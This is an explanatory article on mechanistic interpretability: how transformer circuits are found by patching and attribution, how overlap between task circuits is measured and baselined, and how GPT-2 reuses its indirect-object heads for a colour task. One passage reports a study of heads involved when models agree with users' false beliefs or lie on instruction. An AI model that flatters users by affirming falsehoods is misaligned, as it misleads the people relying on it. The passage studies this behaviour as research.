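# Overlap and reuse of components among circuits for different tasks in language models

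## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for two tasks to share one?

In research on language models, a circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for the model's behavior on one narrow task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Finding circuits is a main goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Researchers have mostly identified circuits one task at a time, which leaves open how the circuits relate to each other. A model might have separate components for every task, or it might reuse the same few components across many tasks. It is hard to determine which, partly because "the same circuit" can mean several things, and partly because the method for finding a circuit affects which components it includes.

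### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then turns the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, at the end of "The keys on the cabinet", a head can copy information from the position of "keys". The MLP block separately transforms the information accumulated at each position. "Component" here means either an attention head or an MLP block.

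Components pass information to each other through the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a shared channel running through the whole model. The stream is a running sum that starts, at each position, as the token's own vector. Every component reads the current sum and adds its output to it. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed an MLP block in layer 20 directly.

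This is why researchers can draw the model as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one. Each component's input is a sum with one term per earlier component, so an experimenter can alter a single edge by changing one term in one component's input and leaving that term unchanged everywhere else. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which much of this work began, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them.

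Circuits can also be built from units smaller than heads and MLP blocks. In models of two to four billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 of these larger components, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, the individual hidden units inside the MLP blocks. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from sparse features instead. These are directions in activation space, found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given activation. In a 70-million-parameter model, fewer than 100 features explained most of the behavior on subject-verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons.

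That made neurons look like a poor unit, but that conclusion hasn't held up. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) got near-perfect results on agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons. They measured the hidden activations inside the MLP block instead of the block's output, and used a better scoring method.

### A task, and a way to test the parts

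Here, a task is a set of clean inputs with expected outputs, a corrupted input for each clean one, and a score. This narrow definition comes from Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* For subject-verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs, so it is high when the model completes the clean input correctly and negative when it responds as if given the corrupted one.

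Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input defines the task to a large extent. This is because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experiments detect only the parts of the model that deal with the *difference* between the two prompts. Both cabinet prompts call for a present-tense verb, in English, after a noun phrase. Any component that handles these shared requirements behaves the same way on both prompts, so the experiment does not detect it. Two tasks could therefore share many components that appear in neither circuit.

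The basic experiment is activation patching. With agreement it goes like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and note the score, say 0.60.
2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet", save the output of every component, and note the score, say −0.50.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved from the corrupted run. Everything downstream of the head recomputes as usual.

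If the score drops from 0.60 to 0.10, the head's output carries information about the subject's number that the model needs. If it stays at 0.60, the head looks irrelevant to this task. Repeating the third step for every component shows where the information travels. To test an edge, the experimenter overwrites the head's output only where it enters one later component.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) maps a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter research model. Such a circuit has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information to the end of the phrase, and favor the matching verb form. In Pythia-1b, 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main pathway.

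Patching can also put clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behavior. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary, but this test can miss redundant parts. If two heads each carry the subject's number and either one is enough, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a sweep through the components one at a time misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real examples of such redundancy, "backup" heads that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

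Ablation, a cruder alternative to patching, removes a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. A component rarely outputs zero on its own, so zero ablation can break a model even when the component has nothing to do with the task. Mean ablation is less disruptive, and Hanna and colleagues (2024) consider it a reasonable substitute for patching.

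### From scores to a circuit

Patching tens of thousands of edges one by one takes tens of thousands of runs, for every prompt pair. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once with calculus. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

estimated effect = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (gradient of the score with respect to the input of *v*)

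where the dot is a dot product of vectors. The gradient gives how fast the score would move for a tiny change in what *v* receives, and the difference gives how big the change really is. Two forward runs and one backward pass supply these quantities for every edge.

The gradient at a single point can be misleading. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the failure as saturation. Where the score is locally flat at the clean prompt, the gradient is close to zero and the edge looks unimportant, even though swapping in the full corrupted value would flip the answer. EAP-IG ("with integrated gradients") fixes this by blending the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions and averaging the gradients taken at each blend. Five blends were enough in the 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues. The fix made a large difference on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where plain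 EAP gave a useless circuit at every size below 1,000 edges, partly because it gave too low a score to the essential edge from the token vectors into the first MLP block.

To cut a circuit from the scores, researchers rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top *n*. Absolute value matters because some parts of a model push against the right answer, and a full account should include them. The remaining choice is *n*, and for this they need a measure of whether the circuit does the job. That measure is faithfulness. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted value, and computes

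faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full score − corrupted score)

With the invented numbers above, a circuit that scores 0.45 has a faithfulness of (0.45 + 0.50) / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 0.86. Zero means that the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model, and 1 means that it matches the whole model. A value under 1 implies that the circuit leaves out some helpful edges, while a value over 1 implies that it leaves out edges that work against the task. In their 2025 comparison of ten tasks, Hanna and colleagues used the smallest *n* that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. For agreement, this averaged 0.71% of the model's edges.

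In the MIB benchmark, attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared EAP-IG on a copying task with ACDC, a slower method that deletes edges one at a time and checks the effect on the model's output. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. They object that ranking edges independently can select edges that don't connect to each other. Comparing two tasks' EAP-IG circuits is therefore much more informative if someone has checked that each circuit can do its own task.

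### Three things that "sharing a circuit" can mean

If two tasks have circuits with many components in common, the weakest interpretation is that the model uses the same *parts* for both. A stronger one is that the parts play the same *role* in both. The strongest is that the two whole circuits run the same *algorithm*. People easily confuse these interpretations, and a toy example shows why they should be kept separate.

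Imagine a model with two early MLP blocks (1 and 2), two attention heads (A and B), and two late MLP blocks (3 and 4). It does four tasks:

| Prompt and answer | Circuit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | 1, A, 3 | Block 1 marks the subject as plural, head A carries the mark to the end, block 3 picks the verb |
| "Red or blue? Not red but" → "blue" | 1, A, 3 | Block 1 registers the colors, head A lowers the score of "red", block 3 raises all colors |
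| "France, whose capital," → "Paris" | 1, A, 3 | Block 1 registers the subject, head A carries its identity to the end, block 3 looks up the capital and names it |
| "Yesterday the keys on the cabinet" → "were" | 2, B, 4 | Block 2 marks the subject as plural, head B carries the mark to the end, block 4 picks the verb |

The "are" and "blue" circuits have identical components, but head A carries information about the subject forward in the "are" circuit and acts as a suppressor in the "blue" circuit. Head A has the same role in the "are" and "Paris" circuits, but the algorithms differ. For "are", the model determines the decisive fact before head A moves the information, while for "Paris" it looks the fact up afterwards. The "are" and "were" circuits follow the same steps in the same order but share no components. A count of shared components would rate "are" and "blue" as a perfect match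 and "are" and "were" as unrelated, which is backwards if the aim is to learn how the model works.

(Somebody could object that block 3 has different roles for "are" and "Paris", since picking a verb form isn't looking up a capital. Or one could call both "turning what arrives into the next word", and then the roles match. There's no neutral answer. The more loosely one describes a role, the more tasks share it.)

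In real models, the same parts can do different things in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts about which arrows exist between points A, B and C, and changed only whether the instruction was to check for a path from A through B to C or for a direct arrow from A to C. In one small model, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head. In two larger models, they edited an early activation without changing the written prompt, and the same heads began responding to a different fact. Whether that counts as a new role again depends on the description, because "fetch the fact needed for the instruction" fits both conditions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports a head that is harder to describe as having one role, because it pushes against the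 right answer on rule-following tasks but supports it when the task is to name an antonym.

When circuits are made of coarse units, such as whole MLP blocks, two tasks are likely to share components even if they use different features. As Li and Subramani point out, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so two tasks that depend on different features inside one MLP block will both have that block in their circuits.

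The clearest evidence that different parts can run the same algorithm comes from studies of single tasks. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and found that two heads controlled agreement early on and a third did so later, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The circuits differed between rare and frequent words, but they also differed when the researchers repeated the extraction on words of the same frequency. Edges found for one frequency band still worked for the others, and a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. This case is less extreme than the "are" and "were" rows of the table, because the circuits shared a core and differed in edges that the model could mostly do without. Still, the variation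 between repeated extractions means that some of the mismatch between two tasks' circuits may be noise from the search.

What a researcher can carry over from one task to another depends on which kind of sharing holds. If only the parts recur, disabling a head to change one behavior will probably disturb others. If roles recur, knowing what a head does on agreement gives a decent first guess about what it does on a task nobody has studied. A shared algorithm would let a whole explanation transfer, including its predictions about where the model will fail. If nothing recurs, circuit research has a serious problem, because a separate circuit for every task would leave us no better off than having the full model, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) write in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*.

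## How is the overlap between two circuits measured?

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the components they share, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing the circuits' sizes. Sharing 25 heads is a lot for two circuits of 30 heads and very little for two circuits of 300. Researchers therefore divide the count by the size of the circuits, compare it with the overlap expected by chance, or instead test whether one task's circuit can do the other task. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same two circuits.

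### Counting shared parts

GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads. Merullo and colleagues found a circuit of 29 heads for completing a sentence with the right person's name and a circuit of 28 heads for naming an object's color. The two circuits share 25 heads. In the notation used here, *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two circuits, *s* is the number of heads they share, and *N* is the number of heads in the model.

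| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | s / (a + b − s) | 25/32 ≈ 0.78 |
| Recall of the color circuit by the name circuit | s / b | 25/28 ≈ 0.89 |
| Recall of the name circuit by the color circuit | s / a | 25/29 ≈ 0.86 |
| Intersection over minimum | s / min(a, b) | 25/28 ≈ 0.89 |
| Number of shared heads expected by chance | a · b / N | 29 · 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 |

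Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of heads the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Recall is the fraction of one circuit's heads that the other also contains, so every pair of circuits has two recalls. Intersection over minimum is the number of shared heads divided by the size of the smaller circuit, so it equals the higher of the two recalls.

The first four values are close together only because the circuits are nearly the same size. In the 2025 comparison of ten tasks by Hanna and colleagues, the circuit for naming an object's color contained 3.00% of a model's edges on average, while the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71%. If the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the intersection would be 0.71% of the model's edges and the union 3.00%, so the IoU would be about 0.24, the highest value possible for circuits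 of these sizes. The intersection over minimum would be 1. The recalls would be 1 in one direction and 0.24 in the other, and they would be the most informative of the three measures because they show that one circuit sits inside the other.

Circuit size also distorts recall. A "circuit" consisting of the whole model would have a recall of 1 for every other circuit, and in the 2025 comparison, large circuits tended to have high recall of the others regardless of task. Intersection over minimum has the same problem, and it doesn't show which circuit contains the other.

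A circuit's size depends partly on a cutoff that the researchers choose. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of their search, whereas Hanna and colleagues fixed the faithfulness and let the size vary. Using the same percentage for every task gives circuits of similar size, which avoids the low ceiling that unequal sizes put on IoU, but it leaves the circuit incomplete for a task that needs more components. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

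The measured overlap also depends on whether components or edges are counted. In the nine-task comparison in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues found that every pair of circuits in GPT-2 small had an IoU of at least about 0.25 when they counted components. When they counted edges, the IoU was typically between 0.05 and 0.15. Two circuits can easily contain the same MLP block but connect it to different components.

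### How much overlap would chance produce?

A random choice of 29 heads from GPT-2 Medium's 384 would include, on average, about 2.1 of the 28 heads in the other circuit (28 × 29/384). The actual overlap of 25 heads is about 12 times that.

Chance matters more as circuits get bigger. For two random circuits that each hold a fraction *p* of the model, the IoU comes to about *p*/(2 − *p*). That is 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the model but 0.14 for circuits with 25%, which is roughly the average size that Hanna and colleagues got in 2025 when they built circuits from components instead of edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, correct for this in their comparison of circuits for text and images. They draw two random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones and compute

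normalized IoU = (real IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

A score of 0 now means the overlap is no better than chance, and 1 still means the circuits are identical. In the GPT-2 Medium example, the random IoU is about 0.04, so the correction only lowers the result from 0.78 to 0.77. The correction also doesn't remove the ceiling, so the agreement circuit that sits entirely inside the larger one would still score only about 0.23.

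A more formal approach is the hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that random circuits would overlap at least as much as the real ones. The setup is like drawing *a* balls from an urn of *N* balls, *b* of which are red, and counting the red ones. The probability of exactly *k* shared parts is

P(k) = C(b, k) · C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Adding up P(k) for every *k* from the observed overlap upward gives the p-value. For 25 shared heads it is about 6 × 10⁻³².

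Even a very small overlap can be statistically significant. In the same example, seven shared heads would be significant at the 0.01 level, with an IoU of just 0.14. The overlap can be even smaller when circuits are compared by edges. For two circuits of 300 edges each, out of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, eight shared edges would be enough, with an IoU of about 0.01.

A more serious problem is that the test assumes every component is equally likely to end up in a circuit, which is unrealistic. In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, nearly every pair of tasks overlapped more than this baseline, partly because every circuit included all the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found a similar imbalance in Llama-3.2-3B, where MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit.

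Suppose a model has 700 components, of which 28 are MLP blocks and 672 are attention heads. Two circuits have 70 components each: all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads picked at random. The uniform baseline, which treats every component as equally likely to be in a circuit, predicts 70 · 70 / 700 = 7 shared components. The actual expectation is 28 MLP blocks plus 42 · 42 / 672 ≈ 2.6 heads, or about 31. This is more than four times the uniform baseline, even though the choice of heads has nothing to do with either task.

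Matching the random circuits by component type fixes this, because they then contain all the MLP blocks too. A related imbalance is that MLP neurons so outnumber attention heads that they would determine a combined IoU score by themselves. Nikankin and colleagues therefore compute IoU separately for heads and neurons and average the two results.

Layers create the same difficulty. If the important heads for most tasks sit in the last third of GPT-2 Medium, two circuits effectively draw from 128 heads instead of 384, and the chance overlap rises from 2.1 heads to 6.3. The seven shared heads that passed the uniform test would then be close to the number expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the heads most involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief with those most involved when it evaluates a false statement. Pandey used a stricter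 test, shuffling the labels of the heads within each layer 10,000 times so that the number of important heads per layer stayed the same. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

Even this baseline may be too lenient, because it doesn't account for heads that are useful for almost everything. One remedy is to measure the overlap with tasks that should be unrelated, and I'd put more weight on this comparison than on any p-value. Pandey did this with sentiment and topic and still found 4 to 7 times the overlap expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve judging correctness. So an overlap of five times chance could be about what one gets from any two tasks.

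Ratios to chance are also hard to compare between models. Pandey takes the top √N of a model's N heads for each task. Two such sets share about one head by chance, whatever the size of the model, so the highest possible ratio grows with √N. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads are shared (87%), which is 12 times chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the top 72 are shared, which is a smaller fraction (79%) but 56 times chance.

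### Comparing whole rankings

All of these measures require a cutoff between parts that belong to a circuit and parts that don't. One can avoid the cutoff by correlating the importance of every part on the two tasks. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (N · (N² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a part's rank on one task and its rank on the other. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

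A correlation across all components can mislead because most of them hardly matter for any given task, yet they dominate the result by sheer number. In Phi-4, which has 1,600 heads, Pandey found a correlation of 0.89 between the heads' scores for agreeing with a false belief and for lying on instruction, yet the two tasks shared only 10 of their top 40 heads. Similarly, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that edge rankings from plain EAP correlated better with those from real patching than rankings from EAP-IG did, even though EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits. EAP-IG got the order of the top few dozen edges right.

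Correlations and counts don't show what the shared parts are doing. Pandey's importance score measures how much a head's output changes between two conditions but ignores the direction of the change. When Pandey added a third task, agreeing with opinions on questions that have no right answer, the three tasks shared far more top heads than expected by chance. But the overall direction for opinions was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 (identical directions have a cosine of 1), so the shared heads seem to have carried different information.

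### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness is a more direct test. The experimenter applies the usual faithfulness formula, but runs the circuit for task A on the prompts for task B:

cross-task faithfulness = (score of circuit A on task B − corrupted score on task B) / (full model's score on task B − corrupted score on task B)

In the 2024 study, Hanna and colleagues also scaled the result by the faithfulness of task B's own circuit, so a score of 1 means "as good as that circuit".

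Their main argument for this test is that a circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and still not work. They took a circuit that other researchers had found by hand for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, and looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of its components. The EAP circuit had a faithfulness of zero. For Greater-Than, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41, the equivalent circuit reached only 51% faithfulness. A single missing edge can cause this, as it did with plain EAP on subject-verb agreement.

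Between tasks, the picture is less bleak for overlap. Across all pairs of the nine tasks, the correlation between component IoU and cross-task faithfulness was 0.86. However, much of this comes from the easy cases, where circuits share very little and fail on each other's tasks, or share a great deal and succeed. The trouble is in the middle:

| Circuits | Component IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
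|---|---|---|
| Naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and naming a country ("Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania") | 0.58 | 0.61 for the category circuit on countries, 0.20 for the country circuit on categories |
| Greater-Than with prices and Greater-Than with number sequences | 0.64 | High in both directions |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted both 0.61 and 0.20. The asymmetry probably arises because the category circuit is much larger than the others and so covers more of what the other tasks require. Hanna and colleagues also measured recall, which should capture this. Recall did reflect the category circuit's wide coverage, but it also made unrelated pairs look similar, such as categories and Greater-Than. The size of the overlap was an insufficient measure because some edges matter far more than others.

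Cross-task faithfulness is also an imperfect measure of shared mechanism. Large circuits have an advantage here too. Hanna and colleagues (2025) point out that a circuit can do well on another task partly because it lacks the components that push against the right answer there, so two circuits can differ substantively despite a high score. A low score doesn't show that they have little in common, since one missing essential edge can bring the score close to zero no matter how many other edges match.

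### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

The tests so far ask whether a circuit is sufficient for another task. One can also ask whether the other task needs it. Li and Subramani zero-ablate the circuit for task B and measure how far the accuracy on task A falls. Their specificity gap for task A is

specificity gap = drop on A after ablating A's own circuit − average drop on A after ablating each other task's circuit

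Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Ablating the addition circuit lowers this to 10%, a drop of 80 points, while ablating the circuit of any one of five other tasks lowers it by 75 points on average. The gap is 5 points, so the addition circuit is barely more important for addition than the other circuits. A gap of 60 points would mean that the model has parts that addition needs much more than other tasks do.

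This measure can detect important overlap that IoU can miss. Two circuits might share only a few components, but if those few are essential for everything, ablating either circuit will ruin both tasks. However, a small gap is ambiguous. The tasks could use the same mechanism, or both circuits could contain some basic component without which the model produces nonsense. Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so once every ablation destroys the task completely, the gap is zero however much the circuits differ. The second term is an average over the other tasks, so the result also depends on which tasks the researchers included. For example, adding a near-duplicate of task A will shrink the gap.

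Li and Subramani separately check that a circuit matters at all by comparing the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating a random set of components from outside it, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. This rules out the possibility that the model fails merely because it has lost so many components, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of a small gap.

### Why not weight the parts by their importance?

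Since some edges matter much more than others, a natural solution is to weight edges by their effects. A weighted recall would add up the effects of the shared edges on task B and divide by the total effect of all the edges in B's circuit. If one edge accounts for half of the total, missing it would lower the recall by 0.5. Cosine similarity needs no cutoff. It treats the effects of all edges on a task as a vector and measures the angle between the vectors for two tasks. A weighted graph edit distance puts each edge's effects on the two tasks on a common scale and adds up the differences.

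Hanna and colleagues recommended measures of this kind in 2024. But when they tried the last two in pilot experiments for the 2025 paper, all pairs of circuits got very similar scores. They attribute this to EAP and EAP-IG, which rank edges reasonably well but estimate the size of each edge's effect poorly. Weighted measures depend on those sizes.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how large the errors can be. They compared the estimates from plain attribution patching with the effects of real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from about 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. The largest part of the error comes from curvature, which a gradient at a single point misses:

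error ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network downstream. The curvature at the component itself was almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), which is why a quick local correction doesn't help. Integrated gradients, calculated separately for each component, did reduce the error, but on recalling facts it was still between 32% and 64%. (EAP-IG uses a cheaper version that handles all components at once, so these figures don't carry over to it directly.)

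Such errors can also change which components a circuit includes. One head in GPT-2, known from earlier work to detect repeated tokens, ranks 7th by its true effect on name completion but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out. On Greater-Than, the estimated top five heads included 70.1% of the true top five on average, and a correction for curvature raised this to 83.2%.

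A rough calculation shows how much this could change a measured overlap. Suppose that two tasks rely on exactly the same five heads, and that the search returns five heads for each task, 70% of them correct, with independent mistakes. About 0.7 · 0.7 = 49% of the heads would be in both circuits, and the IoU would be around 0.49 / (2 − 0.49) ≈ 0.32 instead of 1. If 83% were correct, the IoU would be about 0.53. In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent, and a method that overrates the same components on every task will make circuits look more alike than they are.

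### Different methods find different circuits

Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both methods multiply the change in a component's activation by a signal from a backward pass, but RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with rules designed to preserve total attribution from one layer to the next. For each method, they selected the top 10% of components on every prompt and kept those selected on at least half the prompts.

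The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Agreement between methods was even lower, at 0.16, when the units were neurons. The cutoff does not fully explain the disagreement, because the two methods' scores for all components on the same prompt had a rank correlation of only 0.36.

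Part of the difference comes from which components each method selects. EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. A model has only one MLP block per layer, so circuits that consist almost entirely of MLP blocks are bound to overlap. These blocks may be essential to every task, in which case the high overlap is real and RelP underestimates it, or EAP-IG may overrate them. The disagreement between the methods doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing each circuit's faithfulness would only partly help, because several different circuits can be faithful to the same task.

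Pandey's results also depend on the scoring method. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking heads by the change in their output gave 21 shared heads among the top 32 (66%), while ranking them by actual patching gave 3 among the top 15 (20%). The second figure is still above chance, but the two figures suggest very different relationships between the tasks. The choice of method mattered less in Gemma-2-2B, where 13 of 15 heads were shared under the first method and 10 of 15 under the second.

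Intersection-over-union (IoU) scores from different papers aren't comparable if the papers used different methods, cutoffs or units. Comparisons within a study are safer, as long as the method doesn't favor the same components on every task. Even then, an IoU of 0.3 between two tasks is hard to interpret without knowing the IoU between circuits found using separate prompts for a single task. If that is also 0.3, the two tasks may use the same circuit. If it is 0.9, they almost certainly differ in some of the components they use.

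## Does GPT-2 reuse its indirect-object circuit on another task?

Merullo and colleagues first raised the question of reuse in a study they posted in 2023 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. The two GPT-2 Medium circuits that share 25 heads come from this study, but its best evidence of reuse is an experiment in which the researchers fixed the model's mistakes on one task using what they knew about the other.

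### The two tasks

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model finishes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. For example, it should complete "Then, Anna and David had lunch at the park. David gave a key to" with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit's 26 attention heads preserve 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names.

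Colored Objects, adapted from the BIG-Bench collection of tests, asks for the color of an object. The prompt opens with a solved example and then continues with something like "On the table, there is a blue plate, a brown bottle, and a yellow bowl. What color is the plate?" The answer is "Blue". GPT-2 small does this too poorly to study, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, where they found the IOI circuit again. GPT-2 Medium prefers the right name every time on IOI, but it also does poorly on Colored Objects. It always names one of the three listed colors but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

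The prompts share little vocabulary or grammar, but in both, the answer appears earlier in the prompt among distractors, and a repeated word ("David" or "plate") determines which candidate is right.

### The two algorithms

Both studies used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change to a head's output reaches only a chosen destination, such as the final logits or the input of one later head. The researchers found the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads with the largest effect on those heads, and so on back toward the start of the model.

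For IOI in GPT-2 Medium, the altered prompt changed who did the giving ("Anna gave a key to"). The circuit works like this:

1. Duplicate detection: at the second "David", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "David", and induction heads attend to the token right after it. Both add information to the residual stream about the repetition and where the name first occurred.
2. Inhibition: at the last token, "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "David" and pick up this information. Their output changes the mover heads' queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to, so that the mover heads attend less to "David".
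3. Moving: mover heads attend from "to" back to the names and raise the score of whatever they attend to. With "David" inhibited, that is mostly "Anna".

GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, 19.1 (head 1 in layer 19), which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This head attends to the second "David" and has the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference. The negative mover heads in GPT-2 small instead lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

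For Colored Objects, the altered prompt changed only which object the question was about. The first and last steps are nearly the same as before:

1. Duplicate detection: at the second "plate", duplicate-token and induction heads attend back to the first "plate" or to the token after it.
2. Content gathering: at the last token of the prompt, content-gatherer heads attend to the question, mainly to "plate" and "color". Their output changes the mover heads' queries in favor of the color that belongs to the plate.
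3. Moving: mover heads attend to the three listed colors and raise the score of the one they attend to most.

The term "content gatherer" comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. To test whether these heads supply the object's identity in GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues blocked their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance level. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%. Blocking attention to the object's name alone was enough to cause the drop, but blocking attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy, probably because the solved example already shows that the answer is a color.

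The two algorithms differ in the middle step. In IOI, the inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated word, which is the wrong answer, while in Colored Objects the content gatherers steer attention toward the right answer, which is next to the repeated word.

### Which heads differ?

The two circuits overlap by 78%. The seven heads that appear in only one of them fit the difference between the algorithms:

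| Step | Examples of shared heads | IOI only | Colored Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detection | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 | None | None |
| Steering the mover heads | None | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 |
| Changing the score of the answers | Mover heads 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | Negative mover head 19.1 | None |

The shared heads aren't equally important for both tasks. Head 15.14 has the largest effect of any mover head on Colored Objects, while head 18.5 matters much more for IOI.

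The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, even though they're outside its circuit. They attend to the answer in the solved example and to all three listed colors, with no preference for the wrong ones. Their outputs are slightly harmful, since replacing them with those from the altered prompt improves the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token, which often means that a head is doing nothing, and typically gives the colors less than 5% of its attention.

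Merullo and colleagues suspect that timing explains why the model doesn't use its inhibition heads properly here. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question concerns may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run.

### Repairing the model's answers

If the inhibition heads have the same function for colors as for names, making them attend to the wrong colors should make the model more accurate. Merullo and colleagues therefore overwrote the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head at the last token, putting half on each of the two wrong colors. The rest of the model ran as usual.

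| Heads redirected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention didn't turn any correct answer into a wrong one. It isn't a practical way to improve the model, since one has to know the right answer to know which colors are wrong.

The rise in accuracy is not very informative by itself. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colors was likely to raise accuracy. The 78.1% result for this head mainly confirms that it affects colors the same way it affects names. Inhibition head 12.3 also has a small direct effect of this kind, but Merullo and colleagues found it too weak to explain the improvement.

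What happened to the mover heads is much more interesting, because the researchers didn't intervene on them. In the IOI circuit, the inhibition heads work by changing what the mover heads attend to. If the same connection works for colors, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colors and contribute more to the right answer. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, this is what Merullo and colleagues found:

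- The mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%.
- Their direct contribution to the score of the right answer, relative to the wrong ones, roughly tripled.
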